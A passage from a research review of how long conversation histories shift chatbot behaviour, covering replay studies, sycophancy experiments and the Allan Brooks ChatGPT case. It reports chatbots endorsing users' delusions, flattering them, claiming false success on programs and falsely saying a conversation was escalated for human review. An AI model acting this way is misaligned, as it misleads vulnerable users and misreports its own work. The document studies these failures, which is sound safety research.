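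These agents identified as Claude while the whole history was still in their context. After a reset request, a model can therefore describe itself as the default assistant while eighty turns of praise for a café are still in its context.

### Where models end up when they talk to each other

In conversations between models, there is no human user who can change the subject. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, had models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, either with a copy of themselves or with a different model. They converted each reply into a list of numbers representing its content and style, and subtracted the average for its topic. Debates between copies of one model started close to those of other models, then moved towards a region typical of that model. This also happened when the researchers did not assign sides, and selected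 debates ended in similar regions when repeated. Ko and Geiping call these regions *attractors*, a term for states that a system tends to settle into.

The reported separation score is above 1 for every model, but this doesn't show that the models' end points are separate. The score is the average squared distance between two models' end points divided by the spread of one model's end points. The average squared distance always includes that spread, so the score can't fall below 1, and two identical groups would score about 2. The plotted paths and the repeated runs are better evidence of separation.

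When two different models debated, they influenced each other unequally. Claude Haiku drew other models towards its own style, which included a lot of commentary on the conversation itself, while GPT-4.1 nano was easily influenced. A model's style after 20 turns therefore depends partly on its partner.

The best-known end state is the "spiritual bliss" that Anthropic described in Claude Opus 4. According to Ko and Geiping's summary, conversations between two copies moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to exchanges of symbols. In *models have some pretty funny attractor states*, a post on the Alignment Forum, two copies of GPT-5.2 left to talk freely for 30 turns tended instead to start building things, such as a "Growth Contract" that reached version 3.1. In *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, a set of notes on similar tests of Claude, the most common topic was consciousness for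 Sonnet 4 (about 72% of conversations) and "performativity" for Opus 4.6 (about 46%).

These end states suggest that a model without user requests does not always return to being a neutral assistant. Its own tendencies can lead it to behave quite differently.

### Restored tone and restored judgment

*ContextEcho* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) came closest to testing a reset request at the end of a real conversation. The researchers collected 57 long sessions, most of them programming work with AI agents, and copied the context at several points. They ended each copy with a question unrelated to the work, such as what the model's favourite programming language was. A judge scored the answers from 0, if the model simply named a favourite, to 3, if it explained that it had no preferences. As a control, they replaced the session with meaningless filler text of the same length.

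In the main comparison, which used one very long session, 17 of 23 models scored at least 0.3 points lower after the real session than after the filler. The difference usually appeared early and didn't keep growing. Replacing older turns with a summary did not reliably remove it. This seems to conflict with Lu and colleagues' finding that coding keeps a model close to its default, but they measured internal activations during the coding itself, while Ding and colleagues measured how a model talks about itself afterwards. All 23 models were also reading a transcript written by Claude, which for most of them was another company's model.

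The size of the effect also depends on the judge. Across all 57 sessions, five judges disagreed even about its average direction. Drift in newer models ranges from almost none in GPT-6 to 1.2 points in Claude Opus 5.

Each question began with a mild reset request, a sentence asking the model to set the coding task aside for a moment. This did not prevent the drift. In a test on Claude Sonnet 4.5, answers after the real session averaged 0.66 with that sentence and 0.92 without it. Answers after filler, also without the sentence, averaged 2.10.

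The researchers then inserted a stronger reminder before the question. It told the model that it was an AI assistant without aesthetic preferences, and gave a short example of a correctly formatted answer. These are the average scores for four Claude models:

| Model | After filler | After the real session | After the session and the reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 2.38 | 1.67 | 3.00 |
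| Sonnet 4.5 | 1.47 | 0.83 | 3.00 |
| Opus 4.1 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 2.77 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 2.23 | 1.40 | 2.88 |

Ding and colleagues say the reminder restored the assistant's manner, and on their scale it did. But it also left both models farther from their scores in the filler (control) condition than the session had. Opus 4.1 had hardly drifted, and the reminder moved it 1.89 points from its control score. Sonnet 4.5 was 0.64 points below its control score after the session and 1.53 points above it after the reminder. The reminder stated what the questions tested, so the models may simply have been following an instruction.

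Some of the improvement didn't depend on what the reminder said. For Claude Sonnet 5, unrelated exchanges with the same structure, about unit conversions or note headings, produced roughly a third of the gain. The improvement showed no sign of fading after about 100 further messages. By contrast, the corrections in Luthra's experiment wore off within a few turns, but Luthra's simulated users kept returning to the theme that had caused the trouble.

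The reminder's two parts also fixed different problems. The sentence about identity restored the assistant's tone, but the models still broke a simple formatting rule about 70% of the time. The formatting example fixed that but did not change the tone. A model's activations can also recover without its behaviour recovering. When Ding and colleagues pushed Qwen 3 32B back along Lu and colleagues' axis, its activations returned towards the assistant end, but its answers did not become more assistant-like. However, they intervened at only one layer and tried only a few strengths, whereas Lu and colleagues had needed to intervene at several layers.

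None of these studies measured whether a drifted model's assessment of someone's work returned to the clean-context answer. Ding and colleagues asked simple factual questions, such as what 7 times 8 is, and found almost no difference between the real session and the filler, but a conversation's history is unlikely to affect answers to questions that easy.

There is also reason to expect that tone and judgment will not always change together. Helping someone name a café and edit a letter to the landlord is work that keeps a model near its default character, so the model that rates the plan 8 may not have drifted at all. In Lu and colleagues' measurements, the traits closest to Llama's default assistant included "generous" and "supportive". Returning such a model to its default would not necessarily lower an inflated rating. A direct test would record the café rating in a clean context, at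 the end of the conversation, and again after a reminder or an activation cap, and check whether the rating changes when the tone does.

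## Tests that replay long conversations to new models

Ding and colleagues measured drift by copying long sessions and adding a new question to the end of each copy. In this method, *transcript replay*, researchers insert an existing conversation as the model's history, add a user message and record the reply. The model receives the old assistant turns as its own, even if another model wrote them. This also lets researchers see how a model behaves after a conversation that has gone badly wrong, without first making the model go wrong.

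In several of the experiments above, simulated users reacted to each reply, so the conversations diverged. Replay avoids this problem because every model reads the same transcript. A researcher can also cut the transcript at several depths and ask the same question after each cut. But a replay captures only one reply to a bad conversation the model didn't produce, so it can't show whether the model would have got into that conversation itself or would keep its new position once the user objected.

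Most published replays use conversations about delusions, mental health or personal conflicts. They measure whether the replies are harmful or too agreeable, which is a cruder measure than a change in a café plan's rating from 4 to 8.

### One delusional conversation, five models

Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026), in *"AI Psychosis" in Context*, replayed one long conversation to five models. A researcher had held it with GPT-5.0 Instant in ChatGPT in September 2025, playing a depressed and withdrawn fictional user called Lee. Over 116 turns (about 30,000 tokens), the two went from philosophical speculation to the conviction that reality is a computer simulation. By the end, Lee believed he was a system administrator who could edit reality. The chatbot had taken the name Anima and claimed to be conscious, and it was helping Lee keep a log of "glitches".

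The models received either no history, the first 50 turns or all 116, followed by a test message from Lee. In one message he plans to stop his psychiatric medication, and in another he wants to hide his beliefs from his psychiatrist. The researchers tested twelve messages under all three conditions. Four more made sense only after the whole story, so the researchers used them only with the full history.

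Human raters scored 195 of the 200 replies on scales from 0 to 3. The risk score averages four scales, such as accepting the delusion as true and adding to it. The safety score averages four others, such as challenging the belief and directing Lee to outside help. Raters didn't know which model had written a reply, but they knew how much history the model had read. A single rater scored 135 replies. Three people rated 40 replies, and their scores agreed well.

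| Model | Average risk | Average safety | Change with more history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.91 | 0.33 | Risk already 1.65 with no history; no significant change |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.60 | 0.64 | Risk rose from 0.90 to 2.08 |
| GPT-4o | 1.51 | 0.37 | Risk rose from 0.77 to 1.50 to 2.12 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.26 | 2.41 | Safety went from 1.96 to 2.79 to 2.47 |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 0.12 | 2.35 | Safety rose from 1.71 to 2.71 by turn 50 and then levelled off |

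GPT-4o told Lee that it had no emotions or consciousness when it was given no conversation history, but described itself as "an emergent mind" after the full history. Gemini's replies still showed some concern for Lee but expressed it in the delusion's terms. For example, it urged him to keep taking his mood stabilisers because they would protect his ability to catalogue glitches.

GPT-5.2 changed in the opposite direction. When it saw no conversation history, it treated Lee's announcement that he had gained administrator access to the simulation as a metaphor and offered to help him write a creative manifesto. After 50 turns, it refused to design experiments for testing the simulation and warned him that his interpretations were becoming fixed. Claude often stopped the exchange, told Lee that it was a language model and not Anima, admitted that its earlier replies had fed his beliefs, and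 urged him to contact someone he knew.

The averages at full depth are not quite comparable with the others. GPT-4o's overall risk of 1.51 can be reproduced only if its full-depth average covers 15 messages, the 12 shared ones and three of the four extra ones. (The raters did not score the fourth.) The extra messages can't explain GPT-4o's rise. Even if it scored the maximum of 3 on all three, its average on the shared 12 would still be 1.90, and the significance tests used only the shared messages. But the extra messages could account for some of Claude's dip from 2.79 to 2.47.

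Some of the dip was probably real. In two of its full-depth replies to shared messages, Claude reinforced parts of the delusion while arguing against acting on it. It told Lee the log was real, and elsewhere it called itself "Anima, your partner in this" while directing him to outside help.

Lee's history contains evidence as well as contamination, so the replies without history shouldn't be treated as the clean-context answers. His isolation and strange perceptions are reasons to worry about him, and a model that has read about them should reply differently from one that hasn't. The contamination is mainly the chatbot's agreement that the simulation is real. A clean prompt would keep what Lee disclosed and leave out that agreement, but Nicholls and colleagues didn't test one. GPT-5.2's increasing caution may be a sensible response to the evidence in what Lee disclosed. GPT-4o's change is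 much harder to defend, because the model became more accepting of the delusion as the signs of illness accumulated.

### Verdicts from inside the delusion

Two of the messages that appeared only at full depth are requests for the model to judge the conversation itself. In the "Reality Test", Lee asks whether the two of them are on the right track and whether the model can reassure him that the glitches are real. Someone with doubts might well send a message like this, although Lee is asking for reassurance rather than a neutral judgment.

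GPT-4o gave Lee the reassurance he wanted. Gemini accepted the simulation as meaningful and advised a "dual awareness", in which he would keep the belief while functioning normally. Nicholls and colleagues don't describe how the other three models answered this message. Claude's and GPT-5.2's high safety scores suggest that they challenged Lee, but those scores are averages, so they can't confirm how either model answered this message.

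The "Safety Test" comes closer to a reset request. It tells the model that the whole conversation was a test, that Lee was a made-up character, and that real users in crisis have had similar conversations. It then asks it to evaluate its own performance. The raters did not score these replies, but the paper describes those of three models. Gemini admitted that it had missed the signs of a mental health crisis and had helped to build the delusion. GPT-4o defended itself, claiming that it had consistently promoted mental well-being. Grok also struggled to identify specific harms.

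Gemini therefore gave opposite verdicts on the same 116 turns, depending on the last message. It could still recognise the problem with the whole history in context, and one message was enough to make it do so. That is encouraging for reset requests, but the Safety Test does far more than ask for neutrality. It states that the story was false and strongly hints that something went wrong, so a model that agrees with whatever the user implies would also admit fault. Sending the same message after a harmless conversation would show whether Gemini admits fault there too.

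Gemini was also criticising another model's replies. Khullar and colleagues found that models were lenient mainly towards work they had actually produced, so Gemini might have been less critical of its own. GPT-4o's answer is stronger evidence of a failure, because it still defended the conversation when the message came close to stating what was wrong.

A real user in Lee's position could not easily send the Safety Test, because they would have to say that the conversation was fictional, which they don't believe.

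### How far one transcript can be trusted

Nicholls and colleagues collected one reply for each combination of model, depth and message, with the models' usual randomness. To see how much the replies varied, they generated five more for each of two of the 200 combinations. In one, Claude took the same position every time. In the other, Grok responded to a veiled suicidal message by encouraging the idea in four replies and hedging in the fifth. A single reply therefore seems to show a model's usual position but can miss an important exception.

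The gap between the two groups of models is too large and too consistent across messages to be due to chance. The smaller differences are less certain, including Claude's dip at full depth and a slight rise in Grok's risk that narrowly missed statistical significance.

The history came from GPT-5.0 Instant, which complicates the results in two ways. Claude might never have encouraged Lee so far, so the test may put it in a position it would rarely reach. It may also be easier for a model to renounce replies it would not have written. Nicholls and colleagues argue that the situation is still realistic, because users continue old conversations after a company updates its model, and the new model then has the old one's mistakes in its history. GPT-4o and Gemini joined in with the delusion even though another model had written the earlier replies.

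The study used only one story, which became more extreme as it got longer. By turn 116, Lee was more grandiose and more dependent on the chatbot than at turn 50, and the chatbot's claims were wilder. The study had no equally long conversation about something ordinary, so it can't separate the effect of length from the effect of what was said.

### Replaying the conversations of 18 real users

*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) replays real conversations instead of a role-played one. It uses 589 histories of up to 20 messages from the chat logs of 18 people who reported psychological harm from using chatbots. At each user message, the model being tested reads the original conversation up to that point and writes a reply. The researchers score the reply and then discard it, so the next step still uses the original chatbot's words.

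GPT-5.1 scored the replies for 16 behaviours, including endorsing a delusion and discouraging self-harm. The researchers tested 16 models, some at more than one level of reasoning. The table shows how often, in percent, some of these models displayed three of the behaviours. Higher numbers are worse in the first two columns and better in the third.

| Model | Endorsed a delusion | Used metaphysical themes | Discouraged self-harm |
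|---|---|---|---|
| Original transcripts | 85.4 | 92.6 | 28.0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 18.5 | 65.0 | 16.6 |
| GPT-4o | 36.7 | 80.6 | 30.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2 | 41.1 | 70.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.9 | 54.2 | 52.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.3 | 51.8 | 47.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.8 | 85.7 | 25.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.1 | 68.5 | 37.4 |
| Grok 4.20 | 62.3 | 85.3 | 37.4 |

GPT-4o endorsed delusions twice as often as the older GPT-4 Turbo, but OpenAI's later models improved. Claude Opus 4.7 is newer and larger than Haiku 4.5, but it endorsed delusions about as often and discouraged self-harm slightly less often. It used metaphysical themes a little less, but expressed romantic interest in the user about three times as often (31.1% compared with 10.7%). When one user wrote "I told you originally I would make you feel things", GPT-5.4 Mini replied that it had no feelings in the human sense, while the larger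 GPT-5.4 agreed that the user had succeeded.

Reasoning at length did not significantly change GPT-5.4's scores for whole categories of behaviour. In its reasoning before replying, Qwen3.5-397B often justified playing along by treating the conversation as role-play or creative writing. Nicholls and colleagues found the same assumption in some of Grok's reasoning, and Grok never checked it with the user. A model can therefore have an accurate view of the facts and still not use it, because it has misjudged what kind of conversation it is in.

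Every model endorsed delusions less than the chatbots in the original transcripts, but this comparison overstates the improvement. The researchers had picked those passages because they clearly showed the behaviour, so almost any second attempt would show less of it. When GPT-4o, which had written most of the original replies, answered the same messages again, its score for the whole category of delusional behaviour was 50.3%, compared with 86.2% in the transcripts. GPT-5.4 scored 15.6%, so rerunning GPT-4o produced about half of GPT-5.4's apparent improvement. Moore and colleagues add that the original chats may have included system instructions, stored memories or other versions of the model, which a replay doesn't reproduce.

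The judge's scores agreed with human labels only about 78% of the time in earlier validation work. The software that removed personal details sometimes put oddly formal full names into casual chats, which could have signaled to a model that it was being tested.

### More history behind the same messages

Twenty messages is short for conversations of this kind, so Moore and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 again, adding up to 400 earlier messages from the same conversation before each 20-message history. When users expressed suicidal thoughts, GPT-5.4 failed to discourage self-harm in 30.0% of replies with the short history and 41.1% with 350 extra messages.

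That comparison needs some care because the two figures come from different sets of conversations. Only some conversations had 350 earlier messages to add, and there were few conversations to begin with, since the histories for this behaviour came from six people.

The researchers also tried to separate the effect of a conversation's length from the effect of the bad behaviour in it. They fitted a regression to GPT-5.4's scores that held constant the share of earlier assistant replies showing the behaviour being measured. Each extra 100 messages was still associated with about 4 percentage points more delusional behaviour, 6 points more of the behaviours that suggest a personal relationship with the user, and 4 points less discouragement of harm. Sycophancy and active help with harm did not change detectably.

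They conclude that depth has an effect beyond what the earlier replies contain. I don't think the regression shows this. If a tenth of the replies are bad, a history with 200 assistant replies has 20 bad ones and a history with 10 has one. The regression treats these histories as equally contaminated, although 20 examples may well influence a model more than one does. Inserting the same amount of unrelated text, as Ding and colleagues did, would better test whether length alone matters.

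### Two studies that seem to disagree

GPT-5.2 became safer with more conversation history in one study, and GPT-5.4 became less safe in the other. Because the models are closely related, differences between the study designs are the first explanation to check.

The two studies have different starting points. In the study by Nicholls and colleagues, the lowest level is a single message with no history. GPT-5.2 improved between that point and turn 50, then levelled off. Moore and colleagues' lowest level usually includes several earlier messages, and they measured what happened as the history grew from there to hundreds of messages. Both results could be right if the first part of a conversation gives a model evidence that the user is in trouble and the rest gradually makes it less cautious. Claude's dip between turns 50 and 116 would fit this explanation, but it is weak evidence because it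 is a single dip in one model and the extra test messages may partly explain it.

The final messages also differ. Nicholls and colleagues wrote theirs to expose particular dangers, and many would alarm a careful reader. Moore and colleagues used whatever the user said next, which could be as plain as "Of course." A model may catch an obvious warning sign and still go along with an ordinary remark that is part of the same delusion.

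Definitions of delusional behaviour also differ. Moore and colleagues include four behaviours: endorsing a delusion, using metaphysical themes, misrepresenting the model's sentience, and misrepresenting its abilities. With the short histories, GPT-5.4 endorsed delusions in 1.2% of replies but used metaphysical themes in 41.1%. The rate for the whole category could therefore rise because a model uses more metaphysical themes, even if it endorses delusions only slightly more often.

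These explanations are untested, including the simplest one, that GPT-5.4 handles long histories worse than GPT-5.2 did. Running both models on both sets of transcripts, with the same scoring and at the same depths, would settle most of the question. For now, the direction of the effect appears to depend on the model and on which part of the conversation researchers compare.

### Ordinary conversations and stored profiles

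Few users have conversations like Lee's. The personal advice experiment mentioned earlier, in which context made most models more agreeable, used much more typical histories. For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) had 38 American college students use a chatbot running GPT-4.1 Mini for their everyday questions for two weeks. The students sent an average of 90 queries each, and their histories averaged about 34,000 tokens, slightly more than Lee's.

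The researchers then put ten new questions at the end of each history. They adapted these from posts on a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong, using posts where the forum had judged the poster to be at fault. A reply counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the user had done anything wrong. GPT-4o classified the replies and agreed with the majority of three human raters about 82% of the time.

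Each model answered the questions with no history, with the student's chats, and with a short profile of the student that a model had extracted from those chats. The changes are in percentage points:

| Model | Sycophantic with no history | Change with the student's chats | Change with a stored profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
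| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No significant change |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

Gemini sided with the user in roughly three of ten cases without a history and three of four with a profile. (Strictly, the changes describe students who were neither men nor liberals, because the regression has separate terms for those groups, but none of those terms was significant.)

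In this experiment, the answer without history is close to a clean-context answer. The students' chats about coursework and recipes had almost no bearing on whether someone in a made-up conflict had behaved badly. For Gemini, Claude and GPT-4.1 Mini, the change in answers when a profile was added is therefore a fairly direct measure of lost independence. The answers changed without any flattery or pressure about the question.

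It is less clear why the profiles had such a large effect. Jain and colleagues paired each profile with an instruction to personalise the reply, and they suspect the instruction mattered more than the facts in the profile. Giving a model the same instruction with a stranger's profile would help separate the two effects.

Some of the effect of the students' own chats may also come from their presence in the context, regardless of their content. As a control, the researchers used unrelated conversations generated by ChatGPT, joined together to the same length. These raised sycophancy by 5 points in GPT-4.1 Mini and 9 in Gemini, about as much as the students' chats did, and by 15 in Llama. Llama's results are less reliable because the researchers excluded 38% of the students' histories and 55% of the unrelated ones after the model responded to them with gibberish.

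Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 Mini also explained ten political topics, such as immigration and taxes, with and without the student's history. The students then rated how closely each explanation matched their own views. History made no difference on average, but explanations matched a student's views more closely when the model could infer those views from the chats. The students gave different ratings to the two versions in 48% of pairs. It's hard to tell how much of that came from ordinary variation between replies, because the study didn't compare two versions that both lacked the history.

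The profile is the most worrying part for the café owner, because a stored note describing them as a passionate entrepreneur about to open a café could carry over into a new session.

### Developers' tests and the product people use

AI companies also use replays to check their own models. In December 2025, Anthropic described a test of whether Claude can correct course once a conversation has become concerning. The test uses real conversations about mental health struggles, suicide or self-harm, which users shared through a feedback button. Anthropic uses prefilling to insert these conversations as Claude's own history.

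In a separate evaluation from the replays, Anthropic tests Claude in multi-turn conversations about suicide and self-harm. Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 86% of these scenarios and Sonnet 4.5 in 78%, compared with 56% for the older Opus 4.1. These scores don't measure how often a model recovers a conversation that has already gone wrong, which is harder than handling one well from the start.

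More recently, Anthropic reported that Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 when giving relationship guidance, and that it improved in other areas too. This suggests training can reduce sycophancy, but a lower overall rate doesn't show how well a model recovers after it has been flattering someone.

All the academic replays used the programming interface, since a chat product such as ChatGPT doesn't let a researcher insert assistant turns. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, tested whether the programming interface and the ChatGPT website give the same results. They held 56 live conversations of 20 turns each with ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5, half through the interface and half through the website, where research assistants copied the messages back and forth by hand. The language model Kimi K2 wrote the user's side, starting from 14 opening messages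 about conspiracies, mania and pseudoscience.

OpenAI offers the API versions tested here specifically so that people can study how the chat models behave, but ChatGPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as on the website. On the website, it referred users to outside help 40 times as often. ChatGPT-5 differed less between the two and behaved somewhat worse on the website. Testing through the API can therefore make a product look more or less dangerous than it is, and no single correction works for every model.

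Each combination of model and interface had only 14 conversations, and because these were live, the simulated user's messages differed between them. The graders also agreed only moderately with each other. These limitations alone are unlikely to explain a 40-fold difference in referrals, but the smaller gaps for ChatGPT-5 are less certain.

On the website, the two models also changed differently as the conversations went on. ChatGPT-4o recommended outside help most often around the fourth turn and less often after that. ChatGPT-5 seldom recommended it at first, but did so increasingly often, with a peak near the end. Nicholls and colleagues found a similar split between models that get worse with more history and models that get better. Here the split appeared in the actual product, where each model wrote its own side of the conversation.

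Results can also go out of date quickly. In an earlier benchmark's results from August 2025, ChatGPT-5 showed about ten times as much harmful behaviour as helpful behaviour. When Kirgis and colleagues tested it on the same 14 openings through the programming interface in October, helpful behaviour outweighed harmful by a similar factor, although the model's name had not changed.

Their website tests used temporary chats to stop one conversation from influencing the next, so they didn't measure the effect of stored memories. In the experiment by Jain and colleagues, stored memories changed some models' answers far more than the conversations did.

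## Chat logs and case reports from deployed chatbots

Records of real use show what people ask when they themselves begin to doubt a conversation, and what the chatbot answers, whereas in a replay researchers choose the last message. The best-documented case is Allan Brooks's. Brooks, a recruiter from near Toronto, gave his entire ChatGPT history to the New York Times because he wanted AI companies to change their products. *Chatbots Can Go Into a Delusional Spiral. Here’s How It Happens* (Hill and Freedman, 2025) reconstructs what happened from a transcript of more than 3,000 pages.

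### More than fifty reality checks

In May 2025, Brooks asked ChatGPT to explain pi after his son showed him a video about it. They then discussed whether numbers might change over time, and the chatbot called his ideas insightful and later revolutionary. Over 21 days and about 300 hours, Brooks wrote 90,000 words and ChatGPT wrote more than a million. He came to believe they had found a new kind of mathematics that could break the encryption protecting banks and governments.

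Eight hours after the question about pi, he asked ChatGPT whether he sounded delusional, and it replied that he was "not even remotely crazy". Hill and Freedman report that he asked for a reality check more than 50 times and ChatGPT reassured him every time.

Some of these requests raised the right concern. *Man vs. Machine* (Milton, 2026) describes one from 13 May, a week into the conversation, when Brooks asked whether ChatGPT was stuck in a "role-playing loop" and the discovery existed only inside their chat. The chatbot replied that it wasn't role-playing and that he wasn't hallucinating. When he later asked whether it could all have been a hallucination, it insisted, "The work is sound."

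By then the conversation history contained false evidence as well as praise. ChatGPT had written real programs to attack encryption, and when they made little progress, it reported success anyway. A model that believed those reports would have had a reason to call the work sound.

The transcript can't show how much the history contributed to these answers, because nobody put the same questions to the same model in an empty chat. ChatGPT might have given the same reassurance in a new chat. OpenAI had withdrawn an unusually flattering update the month before, and many users already found the chatbot too agreeable. The transcript also can't show what caused Brooks's beliefs. He had no history of mental illness, and the professionals who commented on his case disagree about his state of mind at the time. He has since sued OpenAI.

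### What other chatbots said

Brooks used Google's Gemini at work, and near the end of May he told it what he and ChatGPT had built. Gemini put the chance that it was true at "extremely low (approaching 0%)". Hill and Freedman attribute this answer to Gemini starting fresh, with the whole scenario in the first message.

Milton's later account complicates that explanation. Brooks had already consulted Gemini once, and it had replied that if the theory worked, he would be a modern Einstein. That answer was conditional, but it encouraged him. On 24 May, having realised that his first prompts had been leading, he opened a new chat with Gemini, described the discovery as a hypothetical and asked how likely it was to be incorrect. The better answer therefore followed a change of wording as well as a new chat. Dubois and colleagues similarly found in experiments that questions produced far less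 sycophancy than confident statements.

In a small test, Hill and Freedman also gave excerpts of the transcript to Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash and asked each for the next reply. Both responded much as ChatGPT had, wherever in the conversation they started. When Brooks wrote that he was obsessed with the conversation and hadn't eaten that day, all three chatbots affirmed his breakthroughs and encouraged him to eat.

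| Chatbot | What it had to go on | What Brooks wrote | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | The ongoing conversation | More than 50 requests for a reality check | Reassurance each time |
| Gemini, first time | Brooks's description | Leading prompts | Praise, if the theory worked |
| Gemini, 24 May | Brooks's description, in a new chat | A neutral hypothetical | Chances "approaching 0%" |
| Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash | Fewer than 20 messages of the transcript | His next message to ChatGPT | Confirmation of the breakthroughs |

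Gemini rejected the theory in a new chat, and a Gemini model accepted it after reading part of the old one, but the history wasn't the only difference between the two cases. In the new chat, Brooks asked in neutral words, and he asked a different company's model from the one that had misled him. The newspaper's test used Brooks's own messages, many of which weren't requests for a judgment, and the accounts don't include the version of Gemini he had used. To isolate the effect of the history, someone would have to send the hypothetical of 24 May to one model twice, once with the transcript and once without it.

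Gemini was also judging a summary, so it could call the claim wildly implausible without examining the formulas. It would probably have given the same answer about a real breakthrough by an amateur, but in this case the answer was right. The mathematician Terence Tao looked at the formulas and programs for Hill and Freedman and was not persuaded. He said the work mixed the precise technical meanings of terms with looser ones.

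Reporters contacted Brooks because he had posted about his experience on Reddit after breaking free of the belief. Someone whose chatbot had corrected him at the first reality check would have had no such experience to post about.

### ChatGPT's change of mind

Gemini's verdict eventually changed ChatGPT's. Brooks passed each chatbot's replies to the other for about half an hour, until ChatGPT wrote that the discovery was false and apologised. The earlier conversation was still in the chat, so it did not make a correct answer impossible.

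That is weak evidence that ChatGPT recovered its judgment, though. By the time it conceded, Brooks had stopped believing in the theory and was confronting the chatbot with detailed rebuttals, so a model that simply agreed with him would have conceded too.

ChatGPT then made more false claims, telling Brooks that it had escalated the conversation for human review at OpenAI. *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler found this so convincing that he asked the company whether the chatbot had gained the ability. OpenAI confirmed that it hadn't. ChatGPT was still inventing things that suited what Brooks wanted to hear, even though its apology and frank list of past mistakes could look like independent judgment.

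Adler suggests that chatbots should nudge users to end long sessions and start new ones. A new ChatGPT session might not have been clean for Brooks, because OpenAI had recently introduced a memory feature that draws on earlier chats. The feature is on by default, although users can switch it off. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who reviewed the transcript for Hill and Freedman, pointed out that a new chat with this feature on doesn't start fresh.

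### The logs of 19 people

Brooks's experience could be unusual even among people whom a chatbot has misled. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026), a separate study from DelusionEval, examined a larger set of chat logs, with 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm from using chatbots. Some of these people suffered grave consequences, and one died by suicide.

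The researchers recruited some participants through a survey advertised publicly and by word of mouth. Others came through the Human Line Project, a support organisation where Brooks now works, and journalists referred several more. The team excluded logs that were unreadable, not in English or without signs of delusion. The study can therefore describe what conversations with signs of delusion contain, but not how common they are among chatbot users.

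Most of the messages were too numerous for people to read closely, so Google's Gemini 3 Flash labelled each one for 28 behaviours. Its labels agreed with the majority of three human raters 77.9% of the time in a validation sample. Chatbots showed at least one sign of sycophancy in more than 70% of their messages, according to the published summary by Moore and colleagues. (The introduction to the March preprint says more than 80%, but the preprint's own chart says 70%.)

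The 70% figure rests on a broad definition of sycophancy. In 37.5% of their messages, the chatbots attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas, which clearly fits the usual meaning of the word. But the researchers also counted reflective summaries, in which a chatbot restates what the user has said to signal understanding. These appeared in 36.3% of messages and can be accurate and harmless. The researchers had no logs from ordinary users for comparison, so they couldn't measure how far 70% exceeds what a typical user of the same models would have seen. About 81% of the chats were with GPT-4o.

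The logs contain 4,761 separate chats, with a median length of only 14 messages, and some participants carried the relationship from one chat to the next by hand. One asked the chatbot for a text that would preserve its personality, then pasted that text into new conversations and kept refining it. For that user, a new chat lacked the earlier messages but still contained the cues that had shaped the replies.

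### How users and chatbots influence each other

In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) used 390,447 messages from 19 people's chat logs to study whether users or chatbots keep delusions going. They labeled each message by whether it endorsed a delusion. Users did so in 15.3% of their messages and chatbots in 28.6%. They then fitted a statistical model that predicts each label from the labels before it.

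In the model, every delusional message gives a push towards further delusional messages, and the push fades with each turn. There are four routes, because users and chatbots can each influence themselves and each other. Each route has a strength and a half-life, the number of turns it takes for half of the influence to disappear. Pushes that arrive faster than they fade add up. Strength and average influence are in log-odds:

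| Route of influence | Initial strength | Half-life in turns | Average influence across the logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User's earlier messages on later ones | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot's earlier messages on later ones | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

The user's effect on the chatbot is strong but brief, and much of it has faded by the time the chatbot replies. The figures below are what the estimates imply for a typical participant if influence fades by one turn before it acts, which fits the reported averages. With nothing delusional in the history, about 7% of the chatbot's replies endorse a delusion. One delusional message from the user raises the chance to about 21% for the next reply, but it is almost back to 7% by the third. One delusional reply by the chatbot raises the chance to about 17% for its next reply,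 and the chance is still 12% for the third. A long unbroken run of delusional replies by the chatbot is enough on its own to raise the chance to about 80%.

Users' messages influenced their own later messages almost as strongly as chatbots' messages influenced theirs, and for almost as long. The average influence was nearly three times as large for chatbots, partly because they endorsed delusions nearly twice as often, so more influence accumulated.

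If these estimates describe a causal effect, they help explain why a reality check might fail. A doubtful question from the user would affect the next reply or two, while dozens of earlier assistant turns would keep making further endorsement of the delusion more likely. But Mehta and colleagues modelled only endorsements of delusions, not refusals or corrections, so we can't tell from the logs whether the effect of one honest reply would have lasted as long as that of a delusional one.

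The study also can't establish cause. It shows that earlier messages help predict later ones, but the researchers say something they didn't observe could produce the same pattern. The topic is an obvious candidate, since delusional replies will cluster in a chat about a theory of everything even if none of them influences another. The statistical model allows for differences between people but has no separate baseline for each conversation, so it could count some of this clustering as the chatbot's influence on itself. The labelling might add to the problem, because the language model that labelled each message also read the three before it, and a misreading could carry over to the next label.

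A comparison model in which chatbots had no influence on users fitted the data much worse. This supports the idea of a feedback loop, though the same reservation about cause applies. The experiments in which researchers deleted or replaced a chatbot's earlier replies give stronger evidence that those replies matter.

### What OpenAI has said and changed

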